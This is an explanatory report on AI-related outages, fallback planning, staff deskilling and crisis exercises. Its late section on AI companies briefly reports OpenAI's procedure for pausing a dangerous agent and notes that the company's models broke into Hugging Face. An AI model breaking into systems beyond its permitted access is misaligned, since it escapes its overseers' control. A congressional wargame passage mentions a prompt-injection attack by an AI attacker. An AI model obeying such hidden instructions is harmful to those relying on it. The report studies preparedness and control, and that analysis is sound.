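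The second outage did involve machine learning. Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites, and on 18 November 2025 many of those sites began showing error pages. Cloudflare (2025) published a detailed account within a day. The company uses a machine-learning model to estimate whether each visitor is a person or a bot. The model bases its estimate on a list of about 60 traits, called features. Cloudflare sends a fresh list to its whole network every few minutes so the model can keep up with new bots.

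That morning, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the program that compiles the list began to include duplicate entries. The list grew past the software's limit of 200 features, and the software crashed. Machine learning contributed only indirectly. The model had made no error, but the file was sent everywhere within minutes because of the need to react quickly to new bots.

Customers on Cloudflare's newer software got errors. On its older software, traffic kept flowing, but every visitor received a bot score of zero, so sites that blocked suspected bots turned away real people. Sites on the older software that didn't use the scores were unaffected. The network-monitoring company ThousandEyes also found that the failures were concentrated among services that used the bot filter. A failed safety filter can therefore either stop a service or leave it running with faulty filtering,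 and an organisation should choose between the two in advance. For example, a newspaper might prefer to let some bots in for a few hours, while a bank might prefer to go offline.

Other functions partly worked. People already logged in through Cloudflare's access service could carry on, but new logins failed. Email still arrived, but spam detection was less accurate. Cloudflare's control panel mostly worked, but most customers could not reach it because the login page used a Cloudflare test for telling people from bots, which was also down. Anyone who had planned to use the control panel to route a site around the failure was probably locked out.

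Diagnosis took up much of the time. The list was sometimes good and sometimes bad, so the network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down as well. Engineers sent out an older copy of the list, and most traffic was flowing again about three hours after the first errors. Full recovery took more than five and a half hours, during which a rush of login attempts overwhelmed the control panel a second time.

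OpenAI's outage of 10 June 2025 is among the longest and best documented at an AI company, though no public figures on losses allow such outages to be ranked. According to OpenAI, a routine update to its servers' operating system caused many of the processors that run its models to lose their network connection. At the worst point, about 35% of ChatGPT requests and 25% of requests from business software that uses OpenAI's models failed. Engineers stopped the automatic updates and reinstalled the software on the affected machines. The disruption lasted more than ten hours, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT Down?*.

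Each of the three outages began with a routine change rather than an attack, and the change reached many machines before anyone noticed the problem. The usual precaution is to update a few machines first and watch them. Cloudflare was introducing its database change gradually, but the faulty list that the change produced went to the entire network, so the precaution has to cover everything a change produces as well as the change itself.

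### Driverless cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

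However, a car could also request confirmation before it crossed. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. This time the requests came faster than the company could answer them, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's director of product for driving behaviour later told city supervisors the cars had few problems early in the blackout. The overload built up into the evening.

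*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), filed with the state regulator on behalf of the city's transport and emergency departments, reports that 829 Waymo cars were operating in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They stalled for more than two minutes on 1,593 occasions. In 96% of cases the car eventually drove on, leaving up to 64 cases in which somebody may have had to move it by hand.

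Those delays affected other services. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and a city public transport vehicle by 41. Firefighters heading to the burning substation had to move a Waymo car out of their way. The city cautions that its records cannot separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout, which had already raised emergency calls by about 40%, and that staff busy with the emergency probably left many incidents unrecorded.

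Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began. It did so at 5:55 p.m., more than three hours after firefighters reached the substation, and complaints peaked in the next two hours. Stopping a fleet also takes staff and time, because each car has to get off the road.

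The remote staff were a fallback for individual cars. A fairly small team can support a large fleet as long as the cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once. The number of staff should therefore depend on how many cars might need help in the worst hour rather than on an average day. The same applies to a company that keeps two people to handle whatever its customer-service AI cannot answer.

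Waymo's remedy is to tell its cars about regional outages so that they request fewer human checks when crossing junctions where the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the backlog of requests, but it also removes some human checks when conditions are unusual. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo and the city agreed that the company relied too much on emergency crews to move stalled cars, according to SFCTA, the county's transport authority. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that city supervisors doubted Waymo's promises were enough. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that expand with fleet size.

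### Doing less, switching and working offline

An organisation whose main system fails can offer a reduced service, switch to another provider, work offline or do the work by hand. Most organisations will need to combine some of these options.

Reduced service means keeping the functions that still work safely and dropping the rest. Waymo did this in November 2026. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on 5 November and another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles the next day. Nobody was hurt. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped freeway rides in every city where it offered them. It kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets, although *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Engadget, 2026) notes that avoiding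 freeways could change the routes, length and cost of trips.

This was possible because Waymo could separate freeway driving from the rest of its service. An organisation that wants the same option has to know which functions depend on which systems, decide beforehand what would make it suspend a function, and have a test for when to restore it. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. It resumed freeway rides in July, and the problem returned within four months. California now requires evidence that the corrections work before it lifts the ban.

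During an outage, users can sometimes reach the same model by another route instead of switching providers. On the morning of Cloudflare's outage, ChatGPT's website failed for some users for about three hours, but its phone apps and its connection for business software kept working, so those users could switch to their phones. OpenAI (2025) attributes the failure to a networking supplier that it does not name, though the hours match Cloudflare's almost exactly. Switching to a phone would not have helped on 25 July 2026, when ChatGPT, OpenAI's coding assistant Codex and its business connection all had trouble at the same time. It was the company's fourth incident in four days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit by another outage as ChatGPT, Codex, and APIs stumble together* (2026).

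Moving to a different company's model requires more preparation. The organisation needs a contract with that company, permission to send it data, and prompts tested on its model, since a prompt that works well on one model may work badly on another. Staff also need a way to switch that does not depend on the failed system, as Cloudflare's control panel did.

The second provider must also have enough spare capacity to take on the extra load. ilert, a company that sells incident-management software, describes an OpenAI failure in which one copy of a database became unavailable during maintenance and the remaining capacity in the region could not carry the whole load. When two sites share the work and each runs at 60% of its capacity, the loss of one means the other would have to run at 120%. Two sites can cover for each other only if each normally runs at 50% or less. With three sites, the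 limit is two-thirds, assuming only one fails. This spare capacity is expensive because it earns nothing on most days.

If a large AI provider fails, its customers will turn to the same two or three competitors within minutes, and those competitors may not have enough spare capacity. A plan to switch providers that worked in a quiet test may therefore fail in a real outage. Organisations with essential functions could pay for reserved capacity. Providers can also refuse less important requests when they are close to overload, which engineers call load shedding. After a login failure, OpenAI said it planned to improve load shedding and add spare capacity. It also planned to change how its software retries failed requests, because thousands of programs that keep retrying can prolong a brief fault.

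Offline operation removes the dependence on a network. A clinic can keep a recent copy of its patient list on a laptop or on paper, and a company can run a small open-weight model on its own computer. The copy goes out of date, and the small model will probably make more mistakes than the one it replaces, so this suits tasks that people can check. Equipment on the premises still isn't independent if a supplier can change its software at any time. The computers that crashed after CrowdStrike's faulty update were in their owners' buildings. Delaying every update by a few hours would have kept the faulty file off those machines, but it would also give attackers more time before new protections are installed.

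### Working by hand and clearing the backlog

Manual fallback usually keeps a service going at a fraction of its normal speed. Suppose an office that uses AI to process benefit claims receives 600 claims an hour. If the system fails and staff can process only 200 an hour by hand, the backlog grows by 400 an hour and reaches 2,000 after five hours.

The end of the outage does not clear the queue, because new cases keep arriving. If the restored system can process 700 an hour, 600 of that goes on new arrivals and only 100 on the backlog. Clearing it takes 20 hours. In general:

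Backlog = (arrivals per hour − manual capacity per hour) × hours of outage

Hours to clear = backlog ÷ (restored capacity per hour − arrivals per hour)

| Change to the example | Backlog when the system returns | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 20 hours |
| Outage lasts 2.5 hours | 1,000 | 10 hours |
| Staff handle 300 an hour by hand | 1,500 | 15 hours |
| Restored system handles 800 an hour | 2,000 | 10 hours |
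| Restored system handles 620 an hour | 2,000 | 100 hours |

Extra capacity shortens recovery most when a system has little to spare. An efficient office that runs its system at 97% of capacity, as in the last row, would need more than four days to recover from a five-hour failure. Staff could shorten the recovery by continuing to work by hand after the system returns. With a system that handles 700 an hour, adding the staff's 200 an hour would clear the queue in six hours and 40 minutes instead of 20 hours.

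If the office takes cases strictly in order, the longest wait is about three hours and 20 minutes, even though the queue takes 20 hours to clear. But everyone who arrives during the outage or in the 20 hours after it has to wait, which adds up to 15,000 cases. The delay is a nuisance for benefit claims, but even an hour's wait could be dangerous for emergency calls or urgent scans, so staff should sort cases by urgency before they start on the queue. They need a way to do this without the AI system, because in many organisations it normally does the sorting.

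Real backlogs are likely to be worse than the formula predicts. People who get no answer try again, as they did with Cloudflare's control panel, which increases arrivals. Staff also get tired, and someone has to enter the paper records into the system afterwards, which takes up part of the restored capacity.

### Can people still do the work?

The figure of 200 an hour assumes staff who are still good at the job. The evidence that AI may erode such skills comes mainly from medicine. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (*The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four centres in Poland that had introduced AI that highlights suspicious growths on the screen. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera, done partly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The researchers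 compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of 648 patients examined without its help afterwards. The rate fell by six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the AI's highlighting and searched less carefully without it.

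The study was observational, so it cannot establish this. It did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, and other things, such as the patients and the workload, may have changed between the two periods. There is some sign that they did, because doctors who had the AI's help in the second period found adenomas in only about 25% of patients, which is also below the original rate. The study covered 19 experienced doctors over a few months and did not measure whether anyone's cancer went undetected. It is a good reason to monitor how doctors perform without AI, but a weak basis for estimating how much skill AI removes.

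A later randomised experiment, reported in Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), tested how people learn with AI. Fifty-two software developers completed tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and half could use an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, without AI, the assisted group scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The experiment covered a single short session and measured how well people learned a new skill, not whether they lost an existing one. For fallbacks, failure to learn may matter more than loss of skill in the long run, because experienced staff retire and their successors may never have done the job by hand.

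Aviation has a longer record of automation. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with various automatic systems switched off. The pilots' hand–eye skills had held up fairly well despite little practice. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handled, such as tracking the aircraft's position without a map display. If the same applies to office and hospital work, staff will remember how to fill in paper forms but may struggle to judge which cases are urgent.

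The obvious remedy is for staff to practise regularly without the system. This can lower the quality of their work, particularly in medicine, where patients may get a slightly worse examination without AI. Practising on simulations or past cases avoids that problem, but may be less demanding than real work. Organisations should at least time their staff on a sample of cases each year. A manager who assumes staff can handle 200 cases an hour when they can handle only 100 will face a backlog of 2,500 cases, which will take 25 hours to clear.

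### Official rules and concentrated suppliers

In July 2026 the British government added large computing failures, which it calls "digital resilience failure", to the National Risk Register, its public list of the most serious risks to the country. The entry draws on the CrowdStrike outage, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* lists possible effects, including the loss of communications, emergency services, transport, border control and financial systems. It reports that the government gives a likelihood of 1% to more than 25% and an impact of moderate to catastrophic. These estimates can justify preparing, but their ranges are too wide to help much in deciding how much to spend.

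Because the government cannot predict every failure, it sensibly uses the register to prepare for consequences that many failures share, such as the loss of an essential service. A hospital that can work for a day without its network is protected whether the cause is a faulty update, an attack or an AI provider's outage. The guide advises companies to find out what their supply chains depend on and to plan for several emergencies at once, such as losing both power and water. IBTimes UK's *UK Warns AI Could Target Water Supplies and Police Systems* reports that ministers and officials will rehearse their own response to cyber threats in a large exercise planned for 2027.

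A government can list a risk and still be poorly prepared for it. Officials told the UK Parliament that the first two years of checks on departments' cyber security had found widespread weaknesses in basic measures, including response planning. They also estimated that 28% of the government's technology was out of date, which makes it harder to defend and more likely to fail during repairs.

According to a commentary for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, UK officials still think of critical infrastructure largely as utilities and physical sites. Their inventories do not adequately capture the risk from a few digital suppliers on which many sectors depend. For example, an inventory can list a hospital, a bank and an airport but omit the company that carries internet traffic for all three.

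The European Union has gone further for finance with its Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. They must keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and test their continuity plans at least once a year. Before a firm hands an important function to a supplier, it must consider whether it would depend too heavily on that company, and it must have a plan for leaving. These duties cover AI services that a bank buys, just as they cover other technology.

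The act also gives European supervisors some authority over the suppliers themselves. They can designate a company as critical to the financial system, inspect it and recommend changes. If the supplier ignores the recommendations, national authorities can, as a last resort, require banks to stop using it. The first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not Cloudflare or OpenAI.

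The rules are strongest on what a single bank can do itself, such as writing and testing an exit plan and keeping a copy of its data elsewhere. But a bank cannot tell whether 50 other banks have named the same alternative supplier, or whether that supplier could take them all on in one afternoon. Supervisors are better placed to find out, because they collect every firm's register of contracts. They could add up the planned moves to each supplier and ask it how much extra work it could accept.

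## Do crisis exercises prepare institutions for AI-driven emergencies?

A plan to switch suppliers or work by hand can look complete and still fail in an emergency. The only person who knows a password may be on holiday, or two departments may each expect the other to make the decision. Institutions hold crisis exercises to find such problems before they cause harm, and governments, armed forces and AI companies now hold them for emergencies that AI causes or makes worse. Exercises seem good at revealing gaps in plans, and there is some evidence that participants learn from them. But there is very little evidence on whether institutions that have practised do better in a real crisis.

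### How an exercise works

Organisers start with an objective, which should be narrow enough for observers to tell whether the participants met it. "Improve cyber readiness" is too vague. A bank might instead test whether its managers can decide within an hour to disconnect an infected payment system. The organisers then write a scenario that forces this decision and invite the people who would make it in a real emergency.

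Exercise planners release the scenario to participants in pieces, called injects, at set times. In an exercise for a bank, managers learn at 9:00 that some transfers have gone to the wrong accounts. At 9:20 the supplier of the bank's fraud-detection model reports that somebody has tampered with it. At 9:40 a video spreads in which the chief executive appears to say that the bank has run out of money. The managers don't yet know that the video is a deepfake. After each inject they have to say what they would do and on whose authority, while observers record the decisions and the times.

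In the debrief, everyone compares what happened with the plan. Suppose the decision took 95 minutes because nobody knew whether the head of technology could disconnect the system without the chief executive's consent. The remedy is a written rule about who decides, and one named person should be responsible for introducing it by a fixed date. A few months later, the organisers test the same objective with a different scenario, so that participants cannot rely on memory. Without this retest, the bank would not know whether people follow the new rule under pressure.

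### Talking through a crisis and working through one

*Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discussion-based exercises, such as tabletops, from operations-based ones, such as drills and full-scale exercises, in which staff carry out the work. A tabletop is fairly cheap and suits questions of authority, law and communication. But it doesn't test whether participants could do what they say they would, such as restore the payment system from backups within two hours.

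A live technical exercise can test that. Defenders work on a simulated network, or cyber range, while a "red team" attacks it. One of the largest is Locked Shields, which NATO's cyber defence centre in Tallinn runs. The 2026 edition involved more than 4,000 defenders from 41 nations, according to CCDCOE's *World’s largest cyber defence exercise Locked Shields kicks off in Tallinn* (2026). Live exercises take much more preparation than tabletops and can have the opposite weakness, since technicians may be able to restore every machine without having to ask a minister for permission.

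Some tabletop exercises serve purposes other than testing participants. In April 2026 the US Army brought 14 senior executives from companies including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise. According to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026), the aim was to speed up the adoption of AI agents for cyber defence. Such a meeting may build useful relationships, but it isn't evidence that the Army is ready for an attack.

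Organisers can also make a discussion more realistic by showing participants the kind of material they might face. Before the 2024 US presidential election, Arizona ran drills for election officials that used deepfakes of officials. If a facilitator simply announces that "a deepfake is circulating", participants do not have to work out that it is fake, which is the hardest part. An official who hears a superior's familiar voice ordering a change to polling hours has to decide whether to verify the order before acting on it.

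### Who decides, and on what evidence?

Several recent exercises have focused on decisions that senior officials would have to make quickly and with poor information. The American research organisation RAND uses a platform called Infinite Potential to run such games about crises involving artificial general intelligence (AGI) or its approach. AGI broadly means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency* describes a series about losing control of AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* (2026) covers another series, about how a hostile state might exploit unrest about AI.

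RAND ran seven two-hour Societal Warfare games between June 2025 and April 2026. Players acted as the Principals Committee of the US National Security Council, the president's most senior security officials. In the scenario, China runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' anger about losing jobs to AI and their worries about its safety. The campaign then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure.

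Players found it hard to tell protest, foreign influence, hacking and sabotage apart, so they struggled to establish who was behind the campaign in time to respond. They also expected trouble between levels of government, because state and local officials might face the campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or enough understanding of the systems under attack. The hostile messages worked mainly because their targets already distrusted the government and AI companies, and less because the messages were convincing. RAND recommends faster information sharing between agencies, a clear lead authority for campaigns that cross state boundaries, and partnerships with AI developers set up before a crisis.

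These recommendations are sensible, but the games are weak evidence for them. The players included law students, academics and RAND's own researchers as well as former federal officials. All seven groups worked through the same scenario, so a problem that recurred in every game may come from how RAND wrote the scenario. This matters especially for slow attribution, because whoever writes a scenario decides how ambiguous the clues are. In the games, the players also sat on a federal committee. A stronger test of federal–state coordination would put a governor's staff in another room and see what reached them.

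However, Cloudflare's engineers faced a version of the attribution problem in November 2025, when a fault in their own software looked like an attack.

SC Media's *Lawmakers simulate AI-backed cyberattack* describes a related crisis game that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, hosted for members of two US House committees in July 2026. The game began with a Chinese military exercise around Taiwan in the summer of 2027, and the players were unsure whether China was applying pressure, imposing a blockade or preparing to invade. They then learned that suspected Chinese hackers were targeting American ports, railways and airports. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, while others seemed intended to preserve access for later use.

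An AI agent played the attacker. Its makers had trained it on academic research and on public documents about both countries' cyber strategies, according to a committee press release carried by EIN Presswire. The attacks included stolen passwords, interference with the systems that route freight, and AI-assisted misinformation. The final attack was a prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material an AI system reads so that the system will follow them. The members had to decide which networks to defend first, how closely to work with the companies that ran them, and whether moving American forces would deter China or make matters worse.

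Reporters had to leave before play began so the members could speak candidly. This was reasonable, because politicians are unlikely to admit confusion in front of the press. But it also means outsiders cannot judge how well the members did, or whether they would do better next time.

A NATO–Ukraine exercise in Bydgoszcz, Poland, in 2026 gave the opponent more freedom to act. Ukrainian officials played an authoritarian state called Karti, and NATO staff defended its neighbour Perantsa through a power cut, a flood and a hack of the banking system. РБК-Україна's *Українці граючи "за росіян" ледь не перемогли НАТО у кібернавчаннях* reports that Karti spread large numbers of AI-generated posts on social media, accusing Perantsa's government of incompetence and corruption and promising help from Karti. NATO's team replied with appeals for unity and warnings about looting. A jury of academics and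 disinformation specialists ruled that Karti had lost only narrowly in two of the scenarios.

A German officer said that the Ukrainians had worked faster, been more creative and used AI more skilfully. FDD's *AI Is Outpacing NATO’s Hybrid Defense Playbook* (2026), a brief from an American think tank, also concludes that NATO has shortcomings in coordination, awareness and speed. In this game the defenders faced people who were trying to beat them, so the close result is better evidence than a facilitator's impression would be, although it comes from a single game with one pair of teams.

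### Exercises planned for banks and the British government

In October 2026, the G7 finance ministers agreed to hold tabletop exercises on AI-driven cyberattacks. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* reports that finance authorities will use the results to revise their manuals. The scenarios may include cyberattacks strengthened by AI and attacks on AI infrastructure, according to LB.ua's *Економіки G7 планують моделювати атаки за допомогою ШІ на банки* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times.

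In April 2024, the G7 rehearsed a large cyberattack on financial institutions in every member country at once. In the exercise, 23 financial authorities practised communicating and coordinating their responses (HM Treasury, *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector*, 2024). Rehearsing an attack on AI infrastructure as well would be useful because it could test whether banks' exit plans still work when many of them switch suppliers at the same time.

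That would require banks and AI suppliers to take part. Private financial institutions joined in 2024, but a Japanese official said only that they could join the new exercises, depending on the scenario. The authorities should also rehearse what happens after an attack succeeds. The same week, a deputy governor of the Bank of England said banks could no longer assume their defences were immune to AI-enabled attacks, and that the Bank was working with them on recovery.

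Britain's 2027 exercise, Operation ALBISTON SHADOW, will be much larger, lasting several days and involving ministers and hundreds of officials from government and the public sector. Defence Online (2026) calls it the largest British home defence exercise in decades and says it will complement a NATO exercise called CMX27. The scenarios will cover cyberattacks, sabotage and disinformation, according to Asian Trader, a magazine for retailers.

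The government is also revising its "War Books", the classified plans for how departments should act in a crisis, for the first time since 2004. An exercise could show whether officials can follow the new plans, if the government finishes them first and leaves time to correct them afterwards. The announced participants come from the public sector, but private companies run most of the shops, data centres and networks that people would depend on. Unless those companies take part, officials will have to guess how they would respond.

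### Cyber exercises with and without AI

NATO's main annual exercise in collective cyber defence, Cyber Coalition, ended on 4 December 2026 after about a week. The Irish Times (2026) reports about 1,800 participants, while Fakti.bg's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026) reports 1,300. Most took part from their own countries. Teams had defended an imaginary ally in earlier years, but this time they defended digital versions of their own countries, and planners adapted the attacks to each country's real systems. Ireland's teams included 18 people from ESB, the national electricity company, and had to protect a simulated power grid from ransomware. Alarming headlines and misinformation arrived throughout the exercise.

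Alan Sewell, one of the lead planners, told The Irish Times that the exercise does not currently use AI, apparently because of security and ethical concerns. This is an important omission because AI speeds up attacks. Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a NATO assistant secretary general, said the time between finding a software flaw and exploiting it could once be years but might now fall to hours or minutes.

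According to figures that LB.ua attributes to the International Monetary Fund, attackers exploited more than 70% of the counted flaws on or before the day of their publication in 2026, compared with about 20% in 2018. An exercise that gives a team a week between the announcement of a flaw and the first attack therefore prepares it for a case that has become less common.

Crossed Swords, a smaller exercise in Tallinn that trains specialists and their commanders in attack as well as defence, now includes AI. The 2025 edition had 240 participants from about 40 nations, according to ERR News' *NATO's Crossed Swords cyber exercise gets underway in Tallinn* (2025). The exercise's directors were experimenting with AI that year, as Dall and Hladky describe in *Exercise Crossed Swords* (2025). In 2026 the organisers added AI agents and OpenAI's Daybreak technology to the training in offensive operations,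 as Kovacs reports in *NATO’s Crossed Swords Exercise Brings AI Agents Into Cyber Operations Training* (2026).

The two exercises have different purposes and participants, so comparing their results would not show whether AI makes an exercise more useful. A fairer test would give similar teams the same network to defend, some against human attackers and some against attackers with AI agents. If the teams facing AI agents took much longer to restore the network, or lost control of it more often, planners would know that exercises without AI overstate how prepared teams are. Running AI attackers on an isolated range should reduce the security risk, though the organisers would need to make sure the agents stayed there.

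### How AI companies prepare

AI companies are running their own exercises, partly to prepare for the public's reaction. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reprints an Axios report, says that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are privately working through what would happen after a catastrophic event. They think the most likely trigger is a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Many industry insiders told Axios they expected a major event within six to 12 months. OpenAI said its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

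According to the report, the companies' planning includes testing worst cases but focuses mainly on educating members of Congress, because the companies want to influence the laws that would follow a disaster. This may be prudent for them, but it does much less to help a hospital that has lost power. A society that wanted resilience would ask the companies to rehearse emergencies with hospitals.

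OpenAI also has a procedure that outsiders could test. After an alert about a dangerous agent, responders must pause its activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). The company says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but it is judging a known incident with hindsight. An unannounced drill at three in the morning, with a new kind of misbehaviour, would better test whether people respond within the half hour.

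### Confidence, performance and results

Much of the research on whether exercises work comes from health emergencies. Studies measure how prepared participants feel, how well they perform when tested or observed, and how institutions fare in a real crisis. There is most evidence on the first outcome, less on the second and least on the third.

*Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* (2020), a review of courses as well as exercises, includes examples of the first two. In one American study, 120 participants rated their own skills at an average of 2.2 out of 5 before the training and 4.0 afterwards. The average was 4.3 at a later follow-up, but only 59 replied, and those who had found the training useful may have been more likely to do so. In another American study, the average score of 817 people on a knowledge test rose from 72 to 94. This is better evidence,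 because feeling more confident is not enough to raise a test score. Supervisors also assessed the skills of 511 people in that study, but the review gives no figures for the results.

Chambers and colleagues found a similar pattern in 15 studies of public health exercises, most of them tabletops. Ten of the studies described a single exercise. Many relied on feedback from participants and reflections from the exercise's designers, who have an obvious reason to judge it favourably. Only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. One of the more careful studies, of a virtual exercise on emergencies involving children, used independent observers and surveyed participants again after one month and six months.

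The review covered how to design exercises better and excluded studies that only reported outcomes, so it cannot settle whether exercises work. It does cite other research linking exercises to gains in participants' knowledge and confidence, and finding that they help organisations identify gaps in their plans. Chambers and colleagues describe the effect on performance in real emergencies as an underdeveloped area of research, with only a few studies, mostly of hospitals and emergency crews.

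*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) is one of the few studies to look at a real attack. It used surveys and interviews to ask health workers who had responded to the 2017 Manchester Arena bombing about the effect of earlier exercises. These workers can identify which parts of their training they used, but they cannot know how the response would have gone without it.

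Reviewers are sometimes more confident than this evidence justifies. *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (2023) reviewed 29 papers and concluded that exercises are without doubt an excellent tool for improving disaster response. It also called for more rigorous evaluation, which seems better supported than its conclusion that exercises work.

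Unlike most tabletop exercises, cyber exercises allow performance to be observed, because a computer can record when a system goes down and comes back. During Cyber Coalition, a map showed which teams had kept their simulated power grids running. An Irish officer said that one of her country's two teams lost control for perhaps 10 or 15 minutes and the other never did. These results do not show how the teams would have done without earlier exercises, or whether they would do as well on a real grid with older equipment and no warning.

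Better evidence need not be very expensive. A government with 40 agencies to train could run exercises for 20 chosen at random this year, give all 40 the same unannounced test, and then run exercises for the other 20 next year. Real crises are too rare for such a comparison, but institutions could still learn from them. *Simulation exercises and after action reviews* (Copper, Mayigane and colleagues, 2020) describes how World Health Organization staff analysed exercises together with reviews of real emergencies. An institution that kept both kinds of record could check whether faults exposed by an exercise recurred in the next emergency.

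### Scripts, surprises and forgotten lessons

A fair criticism of exercises is that the organisers decide what counts as success. In the Bydgoszcz game, the jury marked down Karti, the attacking side, for not keeping to a consistent story built around a few main messages. A Ukrainian player replied that in real life the messages change every day, citing Russia as an example. If he is right, the jury penalised the attackers for behaving like the opponent they were supposed to represent. Alexandru Fotescu, who studies cognitive warfare in Hamburg, added that the game did not reproduce the strong emotions of wartime.

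Tabletop exercises model emergencies less reliably than flight simulators do, although a person familiar with the G7's plan compared it to testing a pilot's response to emergencies in a simulator. A flight simulator calculates the aircraft's behaviour from well-tested physics, whereas a facilitator has to judge how customers would react to a rumour about their bank. An opponent that chooses its own moves, like the AI agent in the congressional game, makes an exercise less predictable. But the opponent's choices depend on what its makers taught it, and nobody knows whether China would act on the strategies in its public documents.

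Exercises can also prepare people for the wrong crisis. The congressional game was set in a Taiwan crisis in 2027, although US intelligence assesses that China is not planning an invasion that year, according to SC Media. Organisers of a later simulation argued that Washington should prepare for attacks that disrupt civilian services and pressure Taiwan without starting an open war, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent Taiwan simulation highlights US cyberdefense gaps against China, experts warn*. The British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus in 2016, but a coronavirus caused the pandemic four years later.

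Institutions protect themselves best by practising tasks that many crises share, such as reaching staff when the phones are down or deciding who can shut off a network. Other skills transfer less well. A committee that has often rehearsed floods and is used to meeting every morning may be far too slow for AI agents that act within minutes.

The third problem is that institutions identify faults but don't fix them. Britain had not carried out all the recommendations from Exercise Cygnus when Covid-19 arrived. The reasons are often mundane. *Major challenges and barriers for successful management of health exercises* (2025) cites research that found shortages of staff, money and equipment, weak coordination between organisations, and rigid hierarchies. Junior officials may also be reluctant to record that a minister took too long to make a decision.

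An exercise without follow-up could be worse than none if it makes managers feel safer and leads to the overcompensation that Sagan described. The lack of follow-up seems a stronger objection than unrealistic scripts, since even a crude scenario can reveal a missing phone number, but this helps only if somebody then adds the number to the list.

### What a measurable exercise would record

An exercise produces evidence of preparedness if its organisers record the same few quantities each time.

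| Quantity | How to measure it | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the attacker's first action to the first alert that a person reads | Starting the clock when the facilitator announces the attack |
| Time to decide | From that alert to an order from somebody with the authority to give it | Long discussions that end without a decision |
| Time to restore | From the order until the service again works at an agreed minimum level | Untested promises about backups |
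| Wrong decisions | Real attacks missed, and harmless events treated as attacks | Teams that are fast because they shut everything down |
| Recurring faults | Share of the faults found last time that appear again | Fixes that exist only on paper |

A tabletop exercise can measure decision time fairly well, but not detection time, because participants know that something is about to happen, or restoration time, because they don't restore anything. Measuring those requires a live test, preferably one that staff don't expect.

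The benefits office from the earlier example shows why decision time deserves attention. It receives 600 claims an hour, and its staff can process 200 an hour by hand. Suppose that nobody processes any claims until a manager orders the switch to manual work. If detection takes half an hour, the decision an hour and a half, and restoration another three hours, the backlog is:

(2 hours × 600) + (3 hours × 400) = 2,400 claims

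The restored system has spare capacity for 100 claims an hour, so it needs 24 hours to clear the backlog of 2,400. If practice cuts the decision from an hour and a half to half an hour, the backlog falls to 1,800 claims and the office clears it in 18 hours, six hours less than before, without any new equipment.

Passing a single drill is weak evidence of reliability. A team that would fail one time in four has a 75% chance of passing any one drill, a 42% chance of passing three in a row (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) and about a 6% chance of passing ten in a row. Institutions that want to know how reliable they are therefore need many short drills on the decisions that matter most, with different scenarios and different people on duty. A large exercise held every few years is too infrequent to measure reliability, but it may be the only way to find out whether a ministry, a bank and an AI company can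 work together when all three are in trouble.

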